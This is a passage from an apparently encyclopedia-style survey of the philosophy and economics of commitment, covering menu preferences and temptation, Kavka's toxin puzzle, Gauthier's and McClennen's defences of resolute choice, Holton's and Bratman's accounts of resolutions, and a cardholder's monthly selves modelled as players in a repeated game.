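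People who choose a commitment device don't always want to be bound. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered contracts about gym attendance to 1,248 people. Someone who took a contract gave up an unconditional payment for one she would get only if she exercised enough, so she could lose money but not gain any. Many people took it, and they exercised more. But about half of them also took a contract that paid only if they went to the gym *less*. It is hard to see what self-control problem would make both contracts attractive, and Carrera and colleagues conclude that much of the demand came from people valuing the contracts carelessly. Telling people how much they overestimated their future attendance lowered demand. Using a model, the researchers estimated that offering the contracts made people worse off on balance.

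Low take-up is also hard to interpret, because people may turn down a device that would help them, as the pawnshop borrowers did. Take-up alone is therefore weak evidence of how many people need binding.

### Paying to remove a temptation one would resist

In the cases so far, a device is useful because the later self would otherwise abandon the plan. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, complained that economists writing about precommitment had left out self-control. If resisting temptation is unpleasant, someone who is sure she will resist might still pay to have the temptation removed.

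The economists Gul and Pesendorfer modelled this in 2001 by giving people preferences over *menus*, the sets of options from which they will later choose. Each option *x* has a value *u*(*x*), which is what it is worth when nothing else is on offer, and a pull *v*(*x*), which is how tempting it is. The value of a menu *A* is

*V*(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*)

where *x* and *y* each range over the options in *A*. The person chooses the option with the highest *u* + *v*, and she loses the difference between the pull of the most tempting option and the pull of the one she chooses.

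Suppose an apple is worth 10 to an agent and has no pull, while a brownie is worth 4 and has a pull of 3. If both are on the menu, she compares 10 + 0 with 4 + 3 and takes the apple, but resisting the brownie subtracts 3, so the menu is worth only 7 to her. If the brownie's pull were 8, she would compare 10 with 12 and take the brownie, and the menu would be worth 4, the same as the brownie alone.

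| What she expects if both are on the menu | Apple only | Both | Brownie only |
|---|---|---|---|
| To resist, at a cost of 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| To give in | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| An even chance of giving in, with no cost of resisting | 10 | 7 | 4 |

All three people would pay to have the brownie taken away. The one who is certain to give in is the standard present-biased agent. An experimenter can identify her from her ranking of the menus, because once the brownie is on the menu, she doesn't care whether the apple is too. The other two rank the menus identically. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to ask what they expect to choose and then present some of them with the temptation they wanted removed.

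In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) paid participants to do a tedious task and tempted them to give up some of the money to read a sensational personal story that someone else in the room had written. Participants ranked three arrangements: doing the task with no access to the story, having the choice, and getting the story for certain. A partly random procedure then decided which arrangement each person got, so some of those who wanted the story removed had to face the choice anyway.

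Between 23 and 36 percent of participants, depending on how strictly one counts, ranked the menus in the order given by the values 10, 7 and 4 in the table. Only 2.5 percent ranked them as someone sure to give in would. Nearly everyone in the larger group predicted that they would resist, which is evidence that they weren't just unsure of themselves. Their predictions were also accurate, since only one of those who faced the choice read the story, compared with more than 20 percent of the other participants.

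The evidence that resisting took effort is less direct. People did worse at the task when the story was available, which could be because ignoring it took effort, but Toussaert calls this only suggestive. The temptation was also mild. Results vary with the setting, too. Toussaert cites an experiment by Dean and McNeill on menus of work contracts that found no preference for commitment. Her own study of people trying to lose weight found strong demand for removing unhealthy foods from the lunches on offer, though she couldn't see what they ate afterward.

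If some people do pay to avoid the effort of resisting, commitment devices can be useful even to people who would keep to their plans without them. Toussaert's example is a smoking ban, which may help former smokers who would not have relapsed, by sparing them the struggle. A resolute chooser could benefit in the same way. Even if Ana could rely on herself to leave the party at ten, she might still pay to have the host make her leave, because she would enjoy the last hour more without having to argue with herself.

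## The toxin puzzle: whether deciding is enough

Ropes, locks and deposits change what the later self can do or what she would lose by doing it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case whose rules forbid all such devices, so the agent can rely only on a decision.

### A million dollars for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. The billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you are sure is accurate will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking, and you are free to change your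 mind after that.

You would gladly be ill for a day in exchange for $1 million. Harman points out in a 1998 chapter, also called *The Toxin Puzzle*, that the money would be easier to get if the billionaire paid only for the drinking itself. In Kavka's case, drinking gains you nothing by the time you do it. If you plan to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, you don't intend to drink the toxin.

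The billionaire's terms forbid external ways of binding yourself, which would otherwise solve the problem. You can't promise someone who would never release you that you'll drink the toxin, sign a contract giving everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink it, or hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. You also can't hire a hypnotist or arrange to forget the relevant facts.

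Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's reasoning in steps, roughly as follows:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and nothing you do then can change that.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink the toxin.
3. You will have a substantial reason not to drink it, because it will make you ill.
4. You know all this tonight.
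5. You can't intend to do something if you believe that you will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
6. So you can't form the intention tonight, and you can't win the money.

Kavka concludes that we cannot form intentions at will. Telling yourself that you will drink the toxin doesn't make you intend to drink it. He thinks that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe. He also concludes that a good reason to have an intention need not be a good reason to carry it out. He had made similar points in 1978 about the conditional intentions involved in nuclear deterrence.

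Most philosophers accept that an ordinary rational person couldn't win the money just by deciding to drink, but they disagree about why. Mele, in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (1992), gives a counterexample to step 5. Ted is cursed to drink any vial of toxin he comes across, and he can choose only whether to do so intentionally. His intentions also last until he has a sufficient reason to drop them. Ted has no good reason to drink, but he can win the money because he will drink anyway and so has no reason to give up the intention. Mele concludes that the rest of us can't win it because we believe we won't even try to drink.

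Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, traces that belief to the belief that we will have no motive that could explain our drinking. Ted does have such a motive, which is the intention itself. Ordinary people sometimes act from wilfulness too, doing something only because they have decided to. On either account, it seems that a person who was stubborn enough, and knew it, could win the money, though her stubbornness wouldn't make drinking rational.

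### Gauthier's test for plans

David Gauthier agrees with Kavka that you can't intend to do what you believe would be irrational, but he thinks drinking the toxin would be rational. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with a story about two farmers, adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later, and both do better if they harvest together. The neighbour will help her only if he expects her to help him in return, and he can tell whether she is sincere. But she is about to sell her farm and move to Florida, so once he has helped her, she would gain nothing from the work of helping him.

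If the farmer always chooses the action with the best consequences from then on, she won't help her neighbour once he has helped her. She knows this, so she can't sincerely say that she will, and she harvests alone. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same problem, because he needs a driver to believe that he will pay after the lift.

Gauthier's solution is to judge a way of deliberating by everything that follows from having it, including the options it opens up. On his view, you should usually choose the action with the best consequences from now on. But suppose you have committed yourself to a plan by doing something you couldn't have done while intending to abandon it. You should then compare how well your life will go if you carry out the plan with how well it would have gone if you hadn't made the commitment. If carrying out the plan is at least as good, you should do so, even if abandoning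 it would now be better still. If it is worse, the commitment was foolish, and you should do whatever is now best.

To apply this to the toxin, let the money be worth 1,000 to you and the day's illness cost you 10.

| What happens | Value |
|---|---|
| You never form the intention | 0 |
| You form it, get the money and drink | 990 |
| You form it, get the money and don't drink | 1,000 |
| You form it, get no money because the scanner fails, and drink | −10 |

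In the afternoon, with the money in your account, carrying out the plan gives you 990, whereas you would have had 0 if you had never adopted it, so you should drink. Getting the money and then not drinking is worth more, and it can happen, but Gauthier leaves it out of the comparison because nobody can adopt it as a plan. Since you know tonight that drinking will be rational, you can intend to drink. If the scanner fails and you find no money in the morning, you don't have to drink, because drinking would give you −10, which is worse than the 0 you would have had without the plan.

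The same comparison applies to ordinary bargains. If you offered $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50, you should still pay the $100 as long as the item is worth that much to you, because you are no worse off than if you had made no offer. But suppose you promised to meet someone tomorrow, forgetting that you needed the day to prepare for an important interview. You may break the promise if missing the meeting would only slightly inconvenience the other person.

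Threats usually fail the test. Gauthier imagines a farmer who threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane unless his neighbour does her part. If she ignores him and he carries out the threat, he is left with a ruined lane and is worse off than if he had never made the threat. Gauthier admits that this result embarrasses him somewhat, since he had earlier defended nuclear deterrence as rational.

Gauthier had also once held that it is rational to act on any disposition that you had good reason to acquire. Parfit (2001) gives an example in which the only way to avoid becoming another person's slave is to become someone who ignores all threats, so you do. In a momentary lapse, that person then threatens to blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut. On Gauthier's earlier view, it would be rational to ignore the threat and die. He later required you to have reason to believe that acquiring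 the disposition had made your life go better.

Gauthier supports his verdict on the toxin by imagining a more uncomfortable way to win the money. Suppose you could prove your intention to the billionaire by spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth that would release the toxin in the morning. For $1 million, you would probably agree. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational to decide to drink the toxin instead, which would spare you the unpleasant night.

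### Levy's objection to the test

A critic can agree that it would be best to decide to drink the toxin, if you could, and still hold that drinking it is irrational. Levy points out that Gauthier judges the whole plan by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative plan. By the same standard, we should compare the outcome of drinking with that of not drinking. Drinking is then the worse choice, because it brings a day of pain and no benefit. Levy concludes that a rational plan can have an irrational part.

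Gauthier could reply that an action inherits its rationality from the plan it belongs to, but Levy finds no argument for this in Gauthier's work. Believing it would make you richer, but that doesn't show it is true, since Gauthier himself accepts that a belief can be useful and false.

Levy is a little unfair here, because Gauthier does argue that the orthodox theory defeats itself, on the grounds that agents who follow it in pursuing their aims do less well than they could. But he admits that the theory is consistent, so his argument persuades only those who think a theory of rationality should not have this drawback. Defenders of time-slice rationality don't think so. Hedden said of the bookmaker's victim that two selves can lose out together without either being irrational, and he could say the same about someone who fails to win the $1 million. Gauthier's test is also a diachronic requirement,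 since what you ought to do in the afternoon depends on what you did the night before.

### Promising yourself

Perhaps deciding to drink amounts to promising yourself that you will, and the promise gives you a reason to do it. Levy replies that this promise creates no moral duty, because you made it to get rich and it makes little sense to owe anything to a past self who already has what she wanted. The motive alone seems a weak objection, since a promise to a neighbour binds you even if you made it for money. Levy accepts this about promises to others, but thinks the force of a promise to yourself depends on its purpose. The purpose here was to serve your interests overall, and once the money is safe, not drinking serves them better.

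Kavka allows that a promise to yourself could work if you took pride in never releasing yourself from such promises, because the promise would then change your payoffs.

If you owe a friend $5, she can cancel the debt, but you can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* considers a $5 debt to yourself. You could cancel it whenever you liked, so it is hard to see how it could bind you. Kant saw this difficulty in duties to oneself, and the philosopher Richard Moran raises it for resolutions, since anyone who can bind herself by deciding can also release herself by deciding again.

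Warburton, a philosopher writing about New Year's resolutions, suggests that they include a second promise, not to release oneself from the original one. But you could presumably release yourself from the second promise too, and adding a third would not help. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, argues that people can release themselves from their own obligations, and that this is coherent. If he is right, duties to oneself may exist, but they won't help you win the $1 million, because at midnight you know that you will be able to release yourself the next day without losing anything, and that you will want to.

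### Spilling ink tomorrow

Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, discusses Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. When he next has the chance to gamble, he finds that his resolution is only a memory and that nothing prevents him from playing. Ferrero accepts that decisions are easy to revoke and asks how they can still guide later conduct.

His example is a philosopher who realizes that deliberately spilling ink during tomorrow's lecture would illustrate her main point. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk and hit the inkpot, but then she wouldn't be acting. She could hire someone to kill her if she doesn't spill the ink, but then she would choose to spill it for a reason unrelated to the lecture. Or she could simply decide now to spill the ink, and do it tomorrow because it still seems a good way to make her point.

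Many philosophers think that a decision works by giving the later self an additional reason, as an order or a piece of advice might. Ferrero's objection resembles Andreou's dilemma about commitment. The additional reason is redundant if the philosopher still sees the point of spilling the ink, and if she no longer sees it, the reason works on her much as the hired killer would. And if she can set the reason aside at will, it doesn't seem to bind her.

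Ferrero therefore starts from an ideal case in which the philosopher can see all the relevant considerations at any time, without effort. Whenever she considers what to do at the lecture, she reaches the same answer. Deciding tonight gives her no control over what she does tomorrow, but she can still count on spilling the ink and prepare for it, because she will have the same reasons and still appreciate them.

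Real people can't keep repeating their deliberations. Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, gives limited time and attention as one reason we settle on plans in advance. In Ferrero's account, memory usually makes up for these limits. The philosopher mainly remembers the conclusion that she ought to spill the ink, rather than having reached it. She doesn't have to work it out again, but she does have to accept it again, normally just by not questioning it. She remains free to reject it, and so might change her mind for no good reason. Ferrero thinks the philosopher has to run this risk to stay in charge of her own actions.

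A decision of this kind works only if the agent's reasons stay the same. Ferrero therefore leaves the toxin puzzle open. Standard theories hold that your reasons for drinking disappear once you have the money. If that's right, you can't genuinely decide to drink, but you can if the reasons persist.

### A resolution to pay on time

Like the person with the vial, Ruth can foresee that she won't want to carry out her resolution when the time comes. But she avoids the fee by paying on time, not by intending to. She also wants to pay on time when she considers it a month ahead, whereas the person with the vial would rather not drink even at midnight. Hinchman, in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, asks how the toxin case differs from ordinary temptation, in which preferences shift only temporarily. Bratman answers by appealing to later regret. The person with the vial would be sorry to have drunk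 the toxin, but Ruth will be glad next month that she paid.

Ferrero's account doesn't help her much. On the due date she may well remember concluding that she should pay on time. But if she checks that conclusion against the preferences she has that day, she rejects it.

Gauthier's test gives her different results for one bill and for twelve. Suppose that in month 0 she resolves to pay only the first bill on time. On the due date, keeping the resolution weighs 8. Without it, she would have paid late, which weighs 5. Judged by her preferences that day, the resolution has proved foolish and she may drop it. In month 0, when she still wanted to pay on time, she would have disagreed. Gauthier applies his test at the time of action, but in *Assure and Threaten* he sets aside cases in which the agent's priorities have changed.

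A plan to pay all twelve bills on time does pass the test. Even in month 1 she prefers twelve punctual payments to twelve late ones, so she should start by paying the first bill on time. But anyone who accepts Levy's objection will reply that paying the first bill late costs her 5 instead of 8, whatever she does about the other eleven.

If Levy is right, a resolution to pay on time affects whether Ruth does so only by changing what her later self cares about, believes or reconsiders. She will pay on time if breaking the resolution would bother her by more than 3. She may also do so if she comes to believe that breaking it would lead her to pay many later bills late. Or she may pay as soon as the bill is due, without comparing the effort and the fee again, so her preference for paying late never affects what she does. Bratman and the philosopher Richard Holton both give this last possibility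 a large role in their accounts of how resolutions work.

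## One more episode: keeping a resolution under temptation

Nora streams a TV show during her afternoon coffee break. When the break starts, she wants to watch one episode and get back to work, but when the episode ends, she wants another. If she watches it, she doesn't finish her work, and afterwards she wishes she had stopped at one. The case comes from *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, where Thoma tells it about herself.

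| Result | Ranking when the break starts | Ranking after one episode | Ranking after two episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No TV: dull break, work done | Second | Third | Second |
| One episode: good break, work done | First | Second | First |
| Two episodes: long break, work not done | Third | First | Third |

The first two columns have the same pattern as Ana's rankings of the party, so the three types choose as they did there. Naive Nora watches two episodes, sophisticated Nora doesn't start the show, and resolute Nora watches one and goes back to work, although by then she would rather keep watching. To defend resolute Nora, we need a reason for stopping that still applies when she prefers to continue.

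### McClennen's case for resolute choice

McClennen (1993) traces sophisticated Nora's dull break to a principle he calls *separability* in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*. It requires an agent partway through a plan to choose as she would if she faced the remaining options for the first time. If Nora had no plan and had to choose between stopping and watching another episode, she would watch, so separability requires her to do the same in the middle of her break.

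Caring about results isn't enough to reach this conclusion, because Nora ranks the results differently at the start of the break and after one episode. Under separability, only her present ranking of the remaining results counts, which settles the conflict.

McClennen argues that sophisticated choosers pay for precommitment that resolute choosers don't need. Suppose Nora can pay a colleague $2 to take her tablet away after one episode. Sophisticated Nora may well pay. Resolute Nora watches the same episode, does the same work and keeps the $2. She prefers this outcome both before and after the episode. She also stays free to make the choice herself, and can change her plan if her next meeting is cancelled and she has time for a second episode.

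Economists recommend sophisticated choice over naive choice because sophisticated people do better. McClennen replies that resolute people do better still. Only Nora's habit of starting afresh at each choice keeps her from having a good break and finishing her work, so she has a reason to give up the habit. He doesn't assume that she values sticking to plans for its own sake. She acts as if she did because that gets her more of what she wants. He concludes that weakness of will is a sign of imperfect rationality, and that advice about precommitment is for people who are not fully rational.

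He doesn't claim that resolute choice is always rational. Someone who doubts her own capacity to choose rationally has less reason to be resolute. He also doesn't want earlier selves to tyrannize over later ones, so he defends only plans that are *intrapersonally optimal*, meaning that no other plan would be better for one of the agent's selves without being worse for another.

### What the tempted self gains

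McClennen's argument works well against paying the colleague, but less well against watching the second episode. After one episode, Nora is glad that she watched it and that she still has her $2. She will keep both benefits whatever she does next, and she now prefers watching a second episode to stopping.

The test of optimality rules out watching nothing, because Nora always ranks it below one episode. One episode passes the test. Two episodes also pass, because Nora likes two best once she has finished the first, so any change would leave her worse off by her preferences at that point. A resolute chooser decides between one and two by what she preferred when she made the plan, but Nora no longer has that preference when she is tempted.

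Thoma objects that instrumental rationality is about achieving the ends one has, so it can't require Nora to serve her past or future preferences if she doesn't care about them. If she cared enough about finding a result that suits all her selves, she would already rank stopping first. Thoma also denies that Nora's selves could cooperate the way two people can.

The defence fails sooner when we consider only one of Ruth's bills. If Ruth would otherwise pay 0.5 in advance for a guarantee that she will pay on time, being resolute saves both her earlier and her later self 0.5. But if nobody offers a guarantee, a sophisticated Ruth pays late, which is what she wants on the due date. Being resolute would then help her earlier self but make her later self worse off.

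In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, Piper argues that resolute choice doesn't need to be advantageous and can instead be something like a law of rationality in Kant's sense. McClennen resists this because his case against sophisticated choice was that it leaves people worse off.

### Judging the way of deliberating

Nora might instead defend stopping with a *two-tier* argument. We first ask which way of deliberating would serve her best, and then count an act as rational if deliberating that way leads to it, even if she would prefer a different one at the time. Gauthier's test for plans is an example. After one episode, Nora compares keeping her resolution with never having made it. Without it, she would have been sophisticated and watched nothing. She now ranks that outcome last, so by this test she should stop.

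Thoma replies that this argument needs a fixed measure of success. Gauthier's two farmers have one, because each wants the same things throughout. On a preference-at-each-time theory, Nora's measure of success changes with her preferences. When her break starts, the best way of deliberating is one that will make her stop after one episode. Once she has watched it, the best way is one that would have let her resolve to watch two and then do so. Gauthier's test doesn't support that resolution, because when the break starts, she would rather watch nothing than watch two. So after the first episode, when Nora has to use his test, a different way of deliberating would better satisfy the preferences she has then.

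Gauthier had suggested in 1997 that tempted people could be guided by what they want for other days. Even as Nora reaches for a second episode, she wants to watch only one tomorrow. Gauthier called such preferences *vanishing point preferences* and thought people should act on them today too.

Suppose Nora has just finished Monday's first episode and is thinking about the whole working week. She values today's break at 10 if she watches one episode and at 12 if she watches two. She values each later break at 10 if she watches one episode and at 4 if she watches two.

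| Policy | Today | Other four days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always watch one | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Always watch two | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Watch two today and one on other days | 12 | 40 | 52 |

Nora would much rather always resist than always give in, but she would like one exception even more. Thoma points out that Gauthier can exclude the exception only by assuming that Nora must treat similar days alike, which instrumental rationality doesn't require. Even if people who never make exceptions do better in life, today's Nora would prefer to become such a person tomorrow. However, the table assumes that giving in today won't make her more likely to give in later in the week.

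### Refusing to reconsider

Nora can compare these policies only if she reconsiders the question after the first episode. Holton argues in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that willpower consists mainly in refusing to reconsider. He defines a resolution as an intention that is partly meant to defeat desires the person expects to have. Someone who repeatedly vows to give up meat and then gives in is weak-willed, while someone who thinks he ought to give it up but never intends to may only be inconsistent. Dropping a resolution shows weakness only if doing so is unreasonable. If you resolve to go two days without water just to see what it feels like, and you are desperately thirsty after one, it would be stubborn to continue.

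Holton distinguishes rehearsing a resolution from reconsidering it. Nora rehearses hers if she reminds herself that she is stopping after this episode, and perhaps why. She reconsiders it if she suspends it and decides again whether to stop. Under strong temptation, people who suspend a resolution usually abandon it.

As evidence, Holton describes experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel. Children could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait until an adult came in and get two. Children who could see the two cookies were far worse at waiting than children who couldn't, though Mischel had expected the opposite. Seeing the single cookie was just as bad. Children who managed to wait often covered their eyes, sang or invented games, and one took a nap. Holton thinks that seeing the cookies made children reconsider whether to wait. The results fit that explanation, but seeing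 a cookie may instead have made them want it more.

Holton argues that refusing to reconsider a resolution is reasonable, first because people with willpower do better at achieving their long-term goals. He then considers the bootstrapping objection, that a resolution seems to create a reason out of nothing. A young, healthy smoker has good reason to quit soon, but no special reason to quit today instead of next week. If she has resolved to quit today, she should apparently refuse this morning's cigarette, but if she has resolved to quit next week, she may as well enjoy it. Holton considers replying that breaking the resolution will weaken her willpower, but he doubts that this will always outweigh the pleasure of smoking.

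His main answer relies on the difference between reconsidering a resolution and revising it. It may be reasonable for the smoker not to reconsider her resolution, even if she would reasonably decide to smoke if she did. The resolution need not add anything to the case against the cigarette.

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, defends a similar view of plans in general. People often leave a plan alone out of habit, without deliberating whether to reconsider it, and Bratman judges such habits by their consequences. But he limits this two-tier view to avoid what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule worship, following a generally useful rule even when you can see that breaking it would be better.

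These accounts can explain why Nora might sensibly turn off the show without considering whether to watch a second episode. They help less if she has already considered it and prefers to watch. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises an earlier problem. If a resolution includes a further intention to keep the original one, temptation may undermine that further intention too.

### Regret and self-governance

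People sometimes reconsider a resolution and still keep it, so Bratman thinks that refusing to reconsider can't fully explain how people keep resolutions. His example is someone who resolves in the morning to drink only one glass at a party that night. She knows that at the party she will think it better to drink more, and that she will regret it later if she does. She abandons her plan if she drinks more, but acts against her judgement at the time if she stops at one. Neither looks like governing herself over time, even though resisting temptation seems a central case of it.

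She could try to make her judgement at the party match the ones she makes before and after it. But at the party she believes those judgements are mistaken, so it is unclear why she should. She could also value being steadfast, but Bratman doesn't want self-governance to depend on a mere liking for tidiness.

He proposes that governing herself over time is one of her ends, something she wants for its own sake. At the party, this gives her a reason to carry out her plan. If she cares about it enough, she now favours stopping at one glass overall, so she can keep her plan without acting against her present judgement. If she cares more about other things that night, she drinks more than one. In Nora's week, two episodes today are worth 12 to her and one is worth 10, so she will stop after one if governing herself today is worth more than 2.

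For Bratman, wanting to govern herself over time gives Nora a reason to stop but gives the agent in the toxin case no reason to drink, even though drinking would also carry out an earlier plan. He extends the plan to include the agent's later view of what she did. Nora will regret watching a second episode but not stopping, so stopping fits both her earlier plan and her later view. Drinking the toxin doesn't fit the agent's later view, because she will regret it.

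Regret doesn't give the tempted Nora a reason to stop unless she cares about it. On the time-slice view, her regret an hour later has no more authority than a colleague's disapproval. Bratman can accept this, because the reason he gives her comes from an end she has now. But if she lacks that end, or cares about it too little, his account doesn't show that watching a second episode is a mistake. If she cares about it enough, she will prefer to stop, so stopping is also rational on a theory that judges her by her preferences at each time. Bratman explains how someone can keep a resolution wholeheartedly, but not why anyone should act against a preference they hold after taking everything into account.

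### Why success is not enough

McClennen and Gauthier both argue that a way of choosing is rational because it succeeds. Verbeek argues in *Justifying Rational Choice* that success is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality. For example, if you turn down a sure $1 for a one-in-ten chance of $100 and get nothing, your choice may still have been rational.

Even without chance, we may not be able to say what counts as success. We can't tell from Nora's rankings whether one episode or two would be best for her, so we can't judge her way of choosing by whether she gets the best result. McClennen might agree, since, as Verbeek notes, he claims that resolute choice is superior only where the earlier and later selves agree on what is best.

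Verbeek also uses an argument from the philosopher David Velleman that resembles Levy's reply to Gauthier. On this argument, we have to discover which way of choosing is correct, and we can't do that by asking which answer we would benefit from accepting, since the billionaire in the toxin puzzle could just as well pay people for being irrational.

Verbeek then describes three people whose preferences shift much as Nora's do, and recommends a different way of choosing to each. The first would like to try an addictive drug once and then stop, but she expects that she won't have the willpower to stop, so she should be sophisticated and never start. The second is Mark, who expects to stop finding girls disgusting. Verbeek thinks he should be naive and let his preferences change.

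The third has to choose among three lotteries whose prizes depend on which of three events happens. She has no idea how likely each event is, so she wants to minimize her greatest possible regret. Her regret is the difference between what she wins and the most she could have won given the same event.

| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Greatest regret with all three available | Greatest regret with only A and C |
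|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | Not available |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

She prefers A at first. But to get A, she has to turn down B and then choose between A and C. With only those two left, she prefers C. Verbeek thinks she should be resolute and take A. Someone who cares about regret should still count the prizes she could have won from B, and if she counts them, her greatest possible regret is $8 with A and $10 with C. A critic could reply that she then prefers A, so she isn't acting against her preferences. Verbeek resists redescribing her options in this way. He concludes that success is only one of several considerations in choosing a way of planning.

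### The desires behind the preferences

Thoma herself gives the best reply to her objection, which is to measure Nora's success by the desires behind her preferences instead of by the preferences. Suppose Nora wants to enjoy her break and to get her work done, and these desires never change. They don't determine exactly how much work a unit of enjoyment is worth, so she could reasonably count it as anything from half a unit of work to three units.

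| | No TV | One episode | Two episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Work done | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Total if enjoyment counts half | 10 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| Total if enjoyment counts triple | 10 | 19 | 20 |

The totals reproduce Nora's ranking when the break starts (enjoyment counts half) and after one episode (enjoyment counts triple). Either ranking fairly summarizes what she cares about throughout the break. But one episode is better than none at every acceptable rate, because she does the same work and enjoys herself more. If her rate changes during the break and she foresees this, she watches nothing. She avoids this worse outcome if she deliberates with a single rate, and the standard for calling it worse doesn't change. If she keeps the rate she started with, she stops after one episode.

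Nora could also avoid the loss by counting enjoyment triple from the start and watching two episodes, so this argument supports being consistent more than stopping. Thoma thinks the argument applies only to some real cases of temptation, and she isn't sure that several rankings can be equally accurate in this way.

Outside this special case, Thoma thinks we have to choose between two positions. If a person's preferences at each moment are the standard of rationality, neither the two-tier argument nor the appeal to cooperation between selves shows that Nora should stop, and unless someone finds a better argument, stopping is irrational. If her deeper desires are the standard, whether she should stop depends on what they are. If they change along with her preferences, the two-tier argument fails as before. If they favour one episode throughout, her preference for another misrepresents what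 she wants, and she should stop because that serves her desires best, whether or not she has resolved to. She may still need a resolution to get herself to stop.

Thoma favours treating deeper desires as the standard, partly because people often form an overall preference and then realize on reflection that it didn't give due weight to everything they cared about. In *Advice for the Steady* (2017), she also argues that the core requirements of decision theory, including the requirement to choose what one most prefers, can be justified only to people who want to have stable dispositions to choose.

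A temporary preference can also be the more accurate one. Thoma borrows an example from Andreou in which a woman makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. What she wants during labour may reflect what she cares about better than her resolution does.

Similarly, whether Ruth should pay on time depends on what she cares about on the due date. If she cares about effort and money as she did a month earlier, and the effort seems larger only because it is close, she is making a mistake that day, and we can say so without requiring her to obey her earlier self. If the effort really does matter more to her because it is immediate, Thoma's view gives no grounds for criticizing her for paying late, even if she had resolved to pay on time.

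## Whether the monthly selves can cooperate

In month 1, Ruth would rather pay all twelve bills on time than pay them all late, since the first series weighs 52 and the second 60. Yet on each due date she does better by paying late, whatever she does in the other months. Prisoners in a prisoner's dilemma face the same problem, and people sometimes escape it by cooperating. If Ruth's monthly selves could cooperate too, she would have a reason to pay on time that didn't depend on obeying an old resolution.

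### Twelve players and a last bill

We can treat each month's Ruth as a player who makes one choice. For her, paying today's bill late is better by 3 (a weight of 5 instead of 8), but she also gains 1 whenever a later player pays on time, because she counts an effort of 4 instead of a fee of 5. With *k* bills left, including today's, paying them all on time weighs 8 + 4(*k* − 1), or 4*k* + 4, and paying them all late weighs 5*k*.

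| Month | Bills left | All on time | All late | Late today, on time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 52 | 60 | 49 |
| 5 | 8 | 36 | 40 | 33 |
| 8 | 5 | 24 | 25 | 21 |
| 9 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 10 | 3 | 16 | 15 | 13 |
| 12 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The first eight selves prefer that all the remaining bills be paid on time. The ninth is indifferent, and the last three prefer that they be paid late, because one or two later payments can't make up for the 3 they would lose today. They are still glad that their predecessors left them no fee to pay, but they can no longer affect that.

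Suppose each self tries to follow the rule of paying on time as long as every earlier self has. The Ruth of month 12 has no later selves to influence, so she pays late. The Ruth of month 11 knows that nothing she does will change this, so she pays late too. The same reasoning applies to month 10, month 9 and so on back to month 1. Eight of the selves would gain if they all paid on time, but none of them can bring this about by paying on time herself.

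But most cardholders don't know which bill will be their last. Suppose there is a chance *s* of another bill after each one, so that Ruth can always expect *s*/(1 − *s*) more. Under the rule, her later selves will all pay on time if she does and all pay late if she doesn't. She saves 3 by paying late but loses 1 on each later bill, so she pays on time if *s*/(1 − *s*) is above 3, which means *s* is above 0.75. The rule is then an equilibrium, in which no self can do better by changing only her own choice. The threat to pay late is also believable, because a self who expects all later selves to pay late does best by paying late too.

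But paying late every month is also an equilibrium, as are many mixtures of the two. The rule is also hard to follow after a lapse. The Ruth who comes after a late payment has just as much to gain from future punctuality as the first Ruth had, so she would like to forgive the lapse and start again. If her predecessor foresees that, she loses nothing by being late. The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, cite both problems as reasons not to explain self-control by an endless game of this kind.

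### Each payment as a precedent

In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012), the psychiatrist George Ainslie also compares a person's successive selves to players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but his players don't punish one another. A recovering alcoholic refuses a drink because taking it would make her doubt that she will stay sober, and if she no longer expects to stay sober, she has little reason to refuse the next one.

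In the table, "late today, on time afterwards" beats both consistent series in every month but the last. Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, points out that a plan with an exception for today will always win if the person believes she can have it. She has to see today's choice as a test case from which she can predict her future choices. Ruth then has to drop the last column and compare the two consistent series.

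Ruth can have reason to pay on time without believing that one late payment will ruin everything. Suppose a late payment would lower her chance of paying on time by the same amount for each of the eleven later bills. In month 1, she should pay on time if that drop is more than 3/11, or about 27 percentage points. With six bills left, the drop would have to be more than 60 points, and with three left, no drop could be large enough. So if Ruth knows when the last bill is coming and reasons backwards from it, the precedents unravel just as the rule did. Ainslie's account suits people who see no definite end and can't fully predict themselves.

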